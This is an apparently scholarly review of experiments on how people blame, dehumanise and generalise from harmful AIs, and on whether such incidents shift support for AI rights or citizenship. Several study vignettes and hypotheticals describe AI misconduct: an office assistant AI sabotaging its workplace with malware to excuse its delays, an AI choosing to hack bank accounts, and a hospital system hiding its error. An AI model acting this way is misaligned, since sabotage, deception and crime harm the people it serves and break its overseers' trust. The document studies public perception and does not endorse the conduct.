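Psychologists have found support for both reactions in studies of human wrongdoers. Gray and Wegner (2009) argue in *Moral Typecasting* that people see two roles in a moral event, the person who does good or evil and the person who receives it. Once people put someone in one role, they struggle to see them in the other, a tendency called moral typecasting. Villains seem tough as well as responsible for what they do, while victims seem easily hurt and free of blame.

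In one of their experiments, 69 people read that Sam had pushed a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard had cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed the two as either 5 or 25 years old. People held Sam less responsible when he was a child, and they thought Roger felt more pain when he was a child.

Gray and Wegner also describe an earlier study in which people compared the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot. The answers varied mainly on two dimensions, agency (such as planning and self-control) and experience (such as hunger, pain and joy). People saw both the robot and God as having agency but little capacity for experience. They thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment if they caused a death, while their reluctance to harm a character depended more on its capacity for experience.

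Dehumanisation theory instead holds that people deny wrongdoers human qualities in general, including agency. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *The Agency of Harmful Agents*, tested the two theories with stories about people. In six experiments, participants attributed less agency to harmful people than to kind or neutral ones. They also considered harmful people less worthy of moral concern, and the lower agency ratings statistically accounted for this reduced concern.

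The two theories differ on whether people would see a harmful AI as better or worse at thinking and planning. Both predict that people would see it as less able to suffer, so neither gives much reason to expect sympathy for it. Sympathy might still grow if signs of intention led people to believe that the AI had feelings too.

Moral typecasting is disputed even for humans. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that the roles of doer and receiver are too narrow a basis for all of morality, and it raises doubts about Gray and Wegner's data.

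### Robots that attack an old man

In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested the theories in three experiments, each about an elderly man walking near a robot. One group of 125 people read about a caregiver robot that either attacked the man or failed to support him when he tripped. Another 112 people saw a picture of a robot swinging a club at him, reaching out to help or not responding. A further 129 watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked him in the back or ran over to help as he fell.

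Participants then rated the attacker's agency, experience and consciousness on seven-point scales. The table compares the attacker's ratings with those of the other robots or, for the animation, with those of the helpful robot and human combined.

| Format | Comparison | Agency | Consciousness | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Failed to support him | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
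| Picture | Tried to help him | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |
| Animation | Ran to help him | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Swiderska and Küster conclude that the results favor dehumanisation. The attacking robot did not seem to have reliably more agency than the alternative in any experiment, although typecasting predicts that it would. The difference in agency was largest in the animation, with a standardised effect of about 0.9, calculated from the published test statistics. The human attacker lost about as much perceived mind as the robot did.

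The evidence that harm lowers perceived mind is weaker than this suggests, because the animation had no neutral version. Participants may have attributed more mind to an agent that helped without attributing any less to one that attacked. This seems to have happened with the pictures. The helpful robot scored 3.39 for experience, the attacking robot 2.67 and the unresponsive robot 2.42, so the attacking robot did not seem less able to feel than the one that did nothing. Swiderska and Küster add that the helpful robot's face may have looked afraid for the man, which could have raised its score.

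The text experiment is closer to a neutral comparison, since the other robot only failed to help. But readers leaned toward seeing the attack as accidental, rating it 2.86 on a scale from 1 ("definitely accidental") to 7 ("definitely intentional"). They may have pictured a malfunction, and a broken robot would seem worse at planning. The animated kick averaged 6.30 on the same scale, so a malfunction can't easily explain the lower agency ratings there.

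Another problem is that the agency scale includes understanding other people and knowing right from wrong. Someone could rate an attacking robot low on these and still think it was good at planning. The researchers report only the combined score, so the results don't rule out that people see a harmful AI as clever but immoral.

These experiments nevertheless provide no evidence that violence makes a robot seem more able to feel. Even with the helpful version included, the animated robot averaged 2.91 for experience, compared with 5.32 for the human. None of the experiments measured views on rights or on other robots, though *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) later examined how people judge other AIs.

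### How much good intentions matter

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) measured moral concern more directly in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, although none of the AIs in their study had harmed anyone. They used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between two products with randomly varied features. A car company might vary price, color and engine size. If buyers choose red cars more often than blue ones across thousands of random pairs, the color must be the cause, because red and blue cars are alike on average in everything else.

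The researchers recruited 1,163 Americans on Prolific and showed each of them 13 pairs of imaginary AIs, for a total of 30,238 descriptions. For each pair, participants chose which AI it would be more morally wrong to harm. The AIs varied on 11 features, and each participant saw seven of them. For example, one AI might be very cooperative, have no body and express no emotions, while the other was somewhat cooperative, looked human and expressed emotions "to a great extent".

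The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to an AI's chance of being chosen. Most rows compare having the feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all.

| Feature | Added chance |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
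| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Is very intelligent, compared with somewhat | 8.4 |

The remaining feature was the AI's purpose. Participants chose social companions 8 to 12 points more often than AIs built for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

The importance of cooperation and moral judgment surprised Ladak and colleagues, because earlier research had emphasised the capacity to feel. They suggest that people find AI threatening and so care most about systems with good intentions, but they didn't measure how threatened participants felt. Expressing and recognising emotions, two of the features with the strongest effects, could also matter because they make an AI seem able to feel.

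A harmful act could change several of these features at once. Suppose an incident makes an AI stop seeming cooperative and moral, but also reveals that it is highly autonomous and more intelligent than people thought. If the effects add up, the first two changes lower its chance of being chosen by 41 points and the other two raise it by 19, for a net drop of about 22 points. The drop is probably smaller for an AI that makes an honest mistake, since people might still see it as cooperative.

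This calculation goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested. "Not at all" cooperative could describe a machine that ignores people as well as one that attacks them. Participants also had to choose one AI from each pair, even if they thought harming either would be fine, so the results show which AIs people would rather protect but not how many people would protect any of them. The researchers also acknowledge that rights are a separate aspect of moral concern.

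### Machines and humans that do the same thing

Experiments on how much people blame an AI seem to contradict each other. For *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of short stories on 5,904 people in the United States. Each story had two otherwise identical versions, one with a human and one with a machine, and participants saw only one of them.

In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the evacuation failed, people judged the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the same decision by the politician. They also rated the politician better than the algorithm when the evacuation succeeded. They judged the two about equally for choosing to save half the town.

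People also judged an autonomous excavator that dug through an unmarked grave more harshly than a human driver who did the same. But in stories about unfair treatment, such as biased hiring, they tended to judge humans more harshly than machines.

Hidalgo says that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, he explains that his team modelled how wrong an action seemed from how harmful and how intentional people thought it was. For humans, the two factors multiplied each other, so a harmful accident seemed much less wrong than deliberate harm. For machines, wrongness depended almost entirely on perceived harm. This implies that people forgive humans more readily than machines for accidents, but forgive machines more readily when the harm seems intentional.

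In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found almost the opposite pattern for outcomes. They told 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, the manager of a farming company's potato fields, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either the weather diluted it harmlessly or many people became ill.

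When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the subcontractor, whether or not it had known. When the robot had known, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people often blame humans more when things turn out badly.

The drop in blame was only just statistically significant for the robot that knew, and was not significant for the robot that didn't. Only about 43 people read each of the 12 versions of the story, so the effect needs to be replicated. There is much stronger evidence that outcomes affected blame differently for robots than for humans and companies.

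Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, because blaming a machine would leave nobody to answer for the damage. If nobody falls ill, there is less need to find such a person, and people can blame the robot freely. The experiment didn't measure how much participants blamed anyone other than Jarvis, so it can't confirm this explanation.

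The two teams partly measured different things. Hidalgo's model predicts how morally wrong an action seems, while the inverse outcome effect concerns blame. These judgments can differ, because someone can think a robot did something terrible and still blame its owner. Stuart and Kneer also asked about wrongness and found hardly any difference between the robot, the human and the subcontractor.

Intention explains some of the remaining conflict. Hidalgo and colleagues would expect people to judge a machine more leniently than a human when it seems to pollute on purpose, but more harshly when the pollution is an accident. Participants did blame the robot less than the human when both knew about the pollution, but they also blamed it less when neither knew. Whether Jarvis knew also mattered a great deal for robots, so the claim that people judge machines only by outcomes is too simple, at least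 for this kind of story.

### The other parties people can blame

How much people blame an AI depends heavily on who else they can blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents based on real ones, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, they gave 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI. Those who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

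To test whether seeing a mind in the AI caused this, Joo gave some participants a more human-like AI. One version was presented as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Among 163 people who rated each party's fault separately on a seven-point scale, the human-like AI scored 3.03 and the ordinary one 2.36. The company's score was slightly higher with the human-like AI (6.04 compared with 5.63), but chance could explain that difference.

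Giving the AI a name and a personality reduced the responsibility assigned to the company only when participants had to divide a fixed total. In a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, 101 people split 100% of the responsibility among five parties. With the name and personality, the AI's share rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

Joo's study is weak evidence that companies can use a human-like AI as a scapegoat. Because the shares of blame had to total 100%, any extra blame for the AI reduced someone else's share. Joo also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither change would have been statistically significant under the more common two-sided test. The company still received more than twice as much blame as the human-like AI.

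Hidalgo and colleagues found that using AI can shift responsibility towards the company. In three of their stories, an advertisement caused public outrage, and participants judged whether the company or the marketer was more responsible, leaning more towards the company when the marketer was an AI than when it was a human. A manager who can blame a human employee may find it harder to blame software. This is compatible with Joo's result, because Hidalgo and colleagues compared an AI with a human, while Joo compared a human-like AI with an ordinary one.

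People blame an AI much more when it decides for itself to do something wrong and the only other party in the story is its user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated the AI's and the user's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

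| What happened | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

The AI did the hacking in every version, so the act can't explain why the first row differs from the others. People blamed the AI more when it had chosen to commit the crime. But they blamed it no more for seeking money and power on its own initiative than for choosing an illegal way to carry out an innocent request.

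Carro and Lagnado also ran a version that included the AI's developer. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and the user as less of one, but they didn't see the AI as any less of a cause. In another version, the human and the AI swapped roles, and participants saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. People therefore seem to hold humans more responsible than machines for the same behavior, although they can hold an AI that makes its own decisions more responsible than its user.

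How much readers blame the AI in the hospital story could therefore depend on how a journalist tells it. If the journalist describes the hospital's managers, the software firm and the programmers, readers may give the AI only a small share of the blame, as Joo's participants did. If the journalist says little about them and emphasises that the system chose to hide the error, readers may mostly blame the AI. That could strengthen their wish to punish it but might not change how they feel about it in other ways. In Joo's experiment with separate ratings, people found more fault with the human-like AI but liked and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

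## How one AI's harmful act changes views of all AIs

Survey questions about AI citizenship are usually about AI systems in general, while a harmful act usually involves only one of them. The act would normally change people's answers only if their judgment of that system affected their view of the others, which researchers call spillover. Spillover also happens between humans. In an experiment that Manoli and Pauketat describe in a review of this research, people's negative view of a criminal extended to the criminal's biological relatives.

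### An assistant that sabotages its own office

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested whether one AI's behaviour affects how people view other AIs, using two experiments with Americans recruited on Prolific. Participants read about an office assistant, described as either an AI or a human, that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information for a department with an important deadline. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment to create an excuse for falling behind. This badly disrupts its coworkers' work, and many of them are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, it installs ordinary software by the standard procedure and work continues as usual.

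Participants then rated both the assistant and its group on three scales from 1 to 7. The first measured how likely they thought each was to act immorally, for example by breaking the law against an authority's orders. The second measured how likely they thought each was to act morally, for example by risking harm to save someone in danger. The third measured moral patiency, using six statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect".

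In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant and rated assistants of the same kind. In the second, 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal and rated both AIs and humans in general. The researchers picked the name because people in a pilot test found it less human than "Jordan" but less machine-like than "XZ103".

The table shows the average ratings of each group after participants read about one of its members.

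| Group rated | Immorality, neutral story | Immorality, harmful story | Patiency, neutral story | Patiency, harmful story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 6.59 | 6.34 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage harmed the reputation of human assistants about as much as that of chatbots. Ratings of moral patiency fell by 0.36 points for human assistants and 0.37 for chatbots, and the researchers found no reliable difference in spillover on any of the three scales.

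The second experiment produced the double standard in the paper's title. After Ezal the AI sabotaged the office, participants rated all AIs 0.63 points lower on moral patiency and 1.10 points higher on immorality. These are standardised effects of about 0.45 and 0.8, calculated from the published averages and standard errors. When Ezal was human, the researchers found no significant change in ratings of humans in general.

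Participants still distinguished between Ezal and other AIs. In the harmful version, Ezal's moral patiency was 1.25 points lower, and the drop for AIs in general was about half as large. Ezal's perceived immorality was 2.79 points higher, and the increase for AIs in general was about two-fifths as large.

The double standard is a difference in how much opinions changed, and doesn't mean people thought AIs were worse than humans. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants considered AIs in general less likely to act immorally (3.61) than other participants considered humans after a neutral story about a human (4.05). Participants did consider AIs much less deserving of moral concern than humans, but they also did so after the neutral story.

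Ratings of humans' moral patiency may also have fallen slightly. The reported averages differ by 0.25 points, and their standard errors are small enough that a direct comparison would probably find a real difference. The type of test the researchers used normally combines the spread of answers from all four groups. Because people disagreed much more about AIs than about humans, this makes a small change in views of humans harder to detect. The main conclusion about patiency still holds, since the fall for AIs was significantly larger than the fall for humans.

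### Errors in the printed figures

Some other averages in the preprint contradict its text. In the first experiment, the researchers write that sabotage lowered the chatbot's own moral patiency, but the printed averages rise from 3.23 to 3.45. The averages for the human assistant are identical to those for human assistants as a group, which suggests a copying error. The researchers also write that perceived immorality rose more for the chatbot than for the human, but the printed averages rise by 1.90 for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human.

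Perceived morality, the second scale, has similar problems. In the first experiment, the printed averages fall by 0.97 points for chatbot assistants and 0.23 for human assistants, yet the researchers report no significant difference between the two changes. The two averages for the neutral story were almost certainly switched by mistake, because swapping them removes the contradiction and reproduces each group's reported overall average. In the second experiment, the overall average for AIs (4.71) is impossible because it is lower than both of the averages it combines (4.73 and 4.95).

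The figures in the table above are more trustworthy because they match the paper's overall averages, except for the moral patiency of humans in general, which differs by a few hundredths.

### Why people might treat AIs as one group

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis suggest that people see AIs as very similar to one another. Psychologists have long found that people notice more variety in groups they belong to than in other groups. Participants know both kind and cruel humans, so they learn little about humanity from one saboteur, but they may think of AIs as near copies of one another. This could also explain the first experiment's results, because most participants probably aren't personal assistants.

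Neither experiment tested this explanation, since the researchers never asked participants how similar AIs seemed to each other. The second experiment also gave the assistant a name, widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and had everyone rate both groups, which may have reminded participants how varied humans are. Any of these changes could have stopped the spillover between humans.

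People's expectations could explain the double standard even if people don't see AIs as especially alike. The researchers mention that people have little experience of AIs and expect them to behave better than humans. The neutral ratings fit this explanation, as participants rated immorality at 2.51 for AIs and 4.05 for humans. A participant with a fairly low opinion of human morals learns little from another bad human, but may be surprised by a scheming AI.

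The researchers also excluded many participants. They say about 18% of recruits in each experiment failed a check that asked whether the assistant was an AI or a human, and they warn that those who remained may have been unusually attentive. By the paper's own counts, total exclusions were 16% in the first experiment and 21% in the second.

These exclusions probably weren't equally common in every group. The group that read about a harmless human was the smallest in both experiments. If the researchers split the 866 recruits for the second experiment equally, they excluded about 31% of that group but about 16% of those who read about an AI. Some people may have assumed that an assistant who "does math calculations" was a machine. Uneven exclusions can make randomly assigned groups differ, which weakens the results for humans. The two AI groups lost similar numbers of people, so the comparison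 between them is more reliable.

The experiments had no group that read no story, so part of the gap between the two AI stories could come from the neutral one, if reading about an AI that does its job properly made people think better of AIs. Participants gave their ratings in the same session as they read the story, and the researchers didn't contact them again. If Zaller and Feldman are right about how people answer surveys, much of the effect could disappear once people stop thinking about Ezal.

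### Mistakes by government algorithms

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) had already tested whether perceived similarity matters in *Algorithmic Transference*, using mistakes instead of deliberate harm. They ran 13 experiments, most of them about government benefits, with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had recalculated her home care and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32. An algorithm made the real decision, but half the participants read that a person had made it.

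Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a sample of 300 people matched to the US population on sex, age and ethnicity, and in another of 202 people with a background in computing or high technology. Standardised effects across the experiments ranged from about 0.3 to 1.

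In a separate experiment, 502 participants read about a failure in Michigan and then rated the similarity of the algorithms, or people, doing such work across the country. Algorithms averaged 5.60 and people 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected mistakes. The gap was just as large among participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms, so knowing more about the technology didn't seem to narrow it.

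That result is only a correlation, and participants rated similarity after predicting the mistakes, so some may have been justifying their earlier answers. The next experiment, with 403 people, is better evidence because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Their average expectation that another algorithm would fail was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who didn't read this. The lower figure is about the same as the expectation for a person (4.45).

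Longoni and colleagues never included a group that read about no failure, so their results can't show how much the news changed expectations, only that people expected more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person. Some of that difference could come from distrust of algorithms that people already had. In several experiments, the researchers tried to prevent this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but that figure didn't distinguish between algorithms and people. Distrust is a poor explanation for the experiment about contractors, though, because people who already distrusted algorithms should have expected more mistakes from them whether or not the algorithms were alike.

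In an experiment with 400 people, only those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 on a measure of discomfort with new technology generalised more from algorithms. The average score was 3.4, so this group included many of the participants.

The gap also disappeared when a person made the final decision with the algorithm's help. After an algorithm failed in Michigan, participants rated the likelihood that an algorithm in Ohio would fail at 5.39 on average if it made the final decision. The average was 4.30 if the algorithm only assisted a person, which was no higher than for a person working alone. Someone who reads about the hospital's scheduling system might therefore worry less about a similar system at her own hospital if a nurse has to approve what it does.

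An incident may damage views of other AIs less if a news story presents it as a company's failure rather than an AI's. In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same miscalculation of benefits to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the likelihood that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They thought that humans had made most of the decisions behind the brand's failure. If this applies to the hospital story, naming the software firm and describing its managers' choices could protect the reputation of other AIs.

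The failures also affected what people said they would do. Participants who read about an algorithm's mistakes were less willing to apply for disability benefits from a state that used an algorithm than participants who read the equivalent story about a person. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and larger for family assistance and consumer protection.

These results only partly agree with those of *The AI Double Standard*, where one human assistant's sabotage counted against other human assistants as much as a chatbot's counted against other chatbots. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis acknowledge the conflict. The type of harm may explain it. People can attribute a benefits clerk's mistake to a bad day, but deliberate sabotage is harder to excuse and may make them suspect that others in the same job would do it too. The two teams also measured different things. Someone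 can expect other algorithms to make mistakes without thinking those algorithms are immoral or caring less about how humans treat them.

### Whether AIs seem unable to learn

More recently, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, also found that people generalise more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, across four experiments in different settings. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

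This explanation seems incomplete unless people also see AIs as somewhat similar. An AI that can't learn will probably repeat its own mistake, but that is no reason to expect a different AI to make the same one. People would also have to believe that the second AI works similarly, or that all AIs are inflexible. The two explanations may therefore describe parts of the same belief.

The best way to limit the damage after an incident may depend on why people generalize from one AI to others. If they do so mostly because AIs seem similar, a rival company could explain how its system differs from the one that failed. If they mainly think that AIs can't learn, explaining how developers have corrected the problem might help more. Neither approach is likely to work as well after deliberate sabotage, because an AI that learns quickly could also seem better at scheming.

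### Whether good behavior spreads too

Friendly contact with one robot can improve people's opinion of robots in general. Manoli and Pauketat describe several studies in which this happened, including one where people and a robot told each other personal details. Positive attitudes after meeting a human-like robot also spread to robots that didn't look human. In one study, people became more positive about robots and more willing to interact with them after just imagining a friendly encounter.

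There is less reason to think that these improvements would make up for a harmful act. Manoli and Pauketat note that the studies were small, covered few kinds of AI and often examined user experience instead of morality. Some people kept their negative attitudes even after a pleasant encounter. The review also found no evidence of lasting change in moral concern for AIs, so the effects of good behavior, like those of bad behavior, may not last.

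People also generalise from an AI's successes. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people inferred too much from an AI's success at tasks humans find hard and from its failure at tasks humans find easy. An AI that spots a rare disease might make people too confident in its other abilities. But the study was about performance, and someone can think an AI is brilliant without thinking it is good or deserves protection.

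No known experiment has compared a good act with a harmful one in a way that shows whether they change views of all AIs equally. Researchers could add a third version of the Ezal story in which the AI stays late to rescue a coworker's project, and *The AI Double Standard* recommends future research of roughly this kind. If the good act raised the moral patiency people attribute to all AIs by much less than the sabotage lowered it, a mixture of good and bad news would gradually reduce concern for AIs.

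### Whether it is reasonable to judge all AIs by one

Generalising from one AI to another makes most sense when both are copies of the same model. Suppose 500 hospitals use identical scheduling software. If one copy hides an error, the other 499 would probably do the same in the same situation, because they have the same tendencies. Humans have no equivalent, since even two clerks who trained together can differ greatly in honesty. But if the first hospital gave its copy unusual instructions, the act is weaker evidence about the other copies.

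One model's harmful act is weaker evidence about a rival company's model than about other copies of the same model, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that any given model tends to hide its errors. A model with this tendency hides half its errors, and a model without it hides 1%. After learning that one copy has hidden an error, she should think it about 85% likely that every copy of that model has the tendency. Suppose she also thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's model has the same tendencies as the first, because the companies train their models in similar ways, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. She should then raise her estimate for the rival's model from 10% to about 32%.

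Her conclusion about the rival depends heavily on that 30%. She should judge the rival's model as harshly as the one that hid the error if she thinks all AIs are alike, and not change her mind about it at all if she thinks they have nothing in common. Ezal's story left out which company made the AI and what else used the same model, so participants had to guess how typical it was. They had reason to think somewhat worse of other AIs, but the experiment can't show whether they overreacted.

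Some hidden traits seem to depend on where a model comes from. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits by training on its output, even when the output appears unrelated to those traits. Cloud, one of the researchers, said this happens only when both models derive from the same base model, a trained model that developers adapt to make their own versions. But unrelated models could still develop the same bad habit if their developers use similar data or reward similar behavior.

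Company names may therefore be a poor guide to which AIs behave alike. Products from two firms that adapt the same base model could have more tendencies in common than two models that one firm built separately. News readers seldom have the information to tell which AIs are similar, so treating all AIs as one group may be the best that many of them can do.

Longoni and colleagues doubt that the generalisation is justified for government algorithms. Agencies either develop their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. When participants learned this, they stopped expecting more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person. Their reasoning may therefore have been sound but based on a false belief about how similar the algorithms were.

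People may be less justified in inferring one kind of failure from another. The study that Marginal Revolution quotes found that people judge an AI's mistakes by how hard the task would be for a human. A clerk who can't add a column of figures is probably bad at accounting, but an AI may fail at one task and do well at the other. Someone who reads that the hospital's system made a basic mistake could therefore underestimate what it and similar systems can do.

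The double standard may be fair. People have met thousands of humans and heard about millions more, so one more case should hardly change their view of humanity. They know much less about how AIs behave when nobody is watching, so each new case should count for more. As people gain experience with AIs, a single incident should affect their general opinion less, unless it reveals a danger they hadn't considered.

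Caring less about how humans treat other AIs is harder to justify. Manoli and Pauketat argue that an AI's ability to tell right from wrong doesn't determine whether humans owe it moral treatment. If other AIs can suffer, Ezal's sabotage doesn't make their suffering matter less. The 0.63-point fall in moral patiency would then be a mistake, even if participants were right to trust AIs less.

However, participants may not have meant that. At least one of the six statements was about whether AIs deserve respect, which can mean admiration as well as decent treatment. A participant could lower her answer because she no longer admired AIs, while still thinking it would be wrong to be cruel to them.

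## Whether the change reaches the question of citizenship

Ezal's sabotage lowered participants' moral concern for AIs in general, but *The AI Double Standard* did not ask them whether an AI should ever become a citizen. Its closest measure is moral patiency, and a participant who already opposed AI citizenship could rate AIs lower on that measure without changing her view on citizenship. No known experiment has asked people about AI citizenship, nationality or legal personhood just after they read about an AI doing harm.

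After an incident, support for AI citizenship would probably fall if people came to care less about AIs, fear them more or expect less good from them. It could rise if people wanted someone to hold responsible, since a legal person can be sued and fined.

### Less moral concern

People who exclude AIs from moral concern tend to reject AI rights. Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans for *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (2022). They measured exclusion by responses to three statements, including one that fairness applies to artificial beings too, and asked about six of the eleven rights in the earlier survey. The correlation between exclusion and support for those rights was −0.81, where −1 would mean that either score perfectly predicted the other.

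If lower concern causes lower support, a story that reduced concern by 0.45 standardised units would reduce support for rights by about 0.36. The correlation probably overstates the link, though, because the two sets of questions overlap. Thinking that fairness applies to AIs is close to thinking that people shouldn't treat them cruelly. Pauketat and Anthis also used factor analysis, which groups survey items whose answers vary together, and found that exclusion, support for rights and willingness to campaign for AI rights fell in the same group. Perceiving a mind in AI is a more distinct measure, and its correlation with support for rights was lower, at 0.43 for current AIs and 0.60 for future ones.

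The rights score also averages six answers, so it can't show whether concern predicts support for a nationality as well as it predicts support for protection from cruelty. The two could differ, since someone can care a great deal about how people treat an animal without wanting it to be a citizen.

### More fear, and less expected benefit

There is only weak evidence that fear turns people against AI citizens. Pauketat and Anthis asked about threats to jobs and safety and about threats to what makes humans special. After they accounted for other attitudes, neither kind of threat reliably predicted moral exclusion, nor did negative emotions such as anger and fear. People who felt more positive emotions towards AIs did exclude them less, with a standardised coefficient of −0.29.

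Fear might still affect moral views after an incident. The researchers suggest that perceived threats may do so only when something brings them to mind, such as reading about AIs replacing workers. Their survey was a general one, not one about an accident. Answers to the three questions about human uniqueness were also not very consistent with one another, so the survey could have missed a real effect.

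Fear of an AI and moral concern for it can depend on different information. In four vignette experiments with 2,702 people, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found that describing an AI as autonomous increased perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did, while describing it as sentient increased moral consideration more. What people learn from an incident is usually about the AI's autonomy. A reader who learns that the hospital's scheduling system hid its error without instructions could therefore become frightened enough to oppose giving it the vote, but still think that cruelty to it would be wrong.

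A harmful act could also make AIs seem less useful. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a chapter on legal personality and AI, asks whether personhood depends on moral worth, on sentience or only on being able to take part usefully in the legal order. Someone who supports personhood for AIs because they can be useful, as people do for companies, could withdraw her support after an incident even if she never thought AIs had feelings.

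The results on positive emotions loosely fit this explanation, but the score combined respect, admiration, excitement and awe with compassion, so it can't separate people who expect AIs to be useful from people who care about them.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking about several rights. If a harmful act mainly reduces the benefit people expect, support should fall for contracts, property and paid work but barely change for protection from cruelty, since people rarely support that protection for economic reasons. If the act mainly reduces moral concern, support for protection from cruelty should fall too. Fear should most reduce support for rights that give an AI power over humans, such as voting. Support for citizenship could fall for all three reasons.

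### The wish to punish

An incident could also increase support for some kinds of legal status. Suppose the company that made the hospital's software has gone bankrupt, and the patient's family wins in court but has nobody to collect from. A reader might decide that the system should have had its own money and that the family should have been able to sue it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons had the same purpose.

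In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested whether the public accepts what this would require. They recruited 3,315 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each a story about harm in medicine or war. The wrongdoer was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants rated the wrongdoer on three four-point scales, numbered 0 to 3 in the table.

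| Rating | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Respondents wanted to punish the machines a fair amount, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. But they opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96 on a scale from −2 to 2) or have physical independence (−0.55), both of which legal punishment would require. A defendant without assets can't pay damages, and Lima and colleagues argue that criminal punishment is hard to imagine for a machine with no independence.

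Participants also doubted that punishment would achieve much. They rated its value as retribution at −0.89 and as a deterrent at −0.75, although they thought machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). A smaller sample of 244 people, chosen to represent the population, gave similar results.

This may be less of a contradiction than Lima and colleagues suggest, because people may understand punishing an AI as switching it off, retraining it or destroying it. Its owner can do all of these without anyone giving it assets, so someone who wants the hospital's system deleted doesn't need to make it a legal person first. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, describes research in which people seemed to see destroying an autonomous vehicle as the counterpart of punishing a human or a company.

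Participants in the machine groups gave their views on assets and independence before they read the story, so the study can't show whether harm makes people more or less willing to grant assets. The researchers could have come close to testing this by asking half the participants after the story instead.

There is slight evidence that people who wanted to punish the machine more were also more willing to grant it legal status. The correlation was 0.11 for letting it hold assets and 0.21 for giving it physical independence, so these links account for only about 1% and 4% of the variation in answers. The order of the questions may also have influenced the results, since someone who had just said that machines should have assets might have felt more comfortable punishing one.

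The wish to hold someone responsible could equally lower support for AI personhood. The Institute for Family Studies' *New report warns about impact of treating AI as legal person* (2026) repeats the old objection that personhood could shield AI from accountability and adds that it could give developers more freedom.

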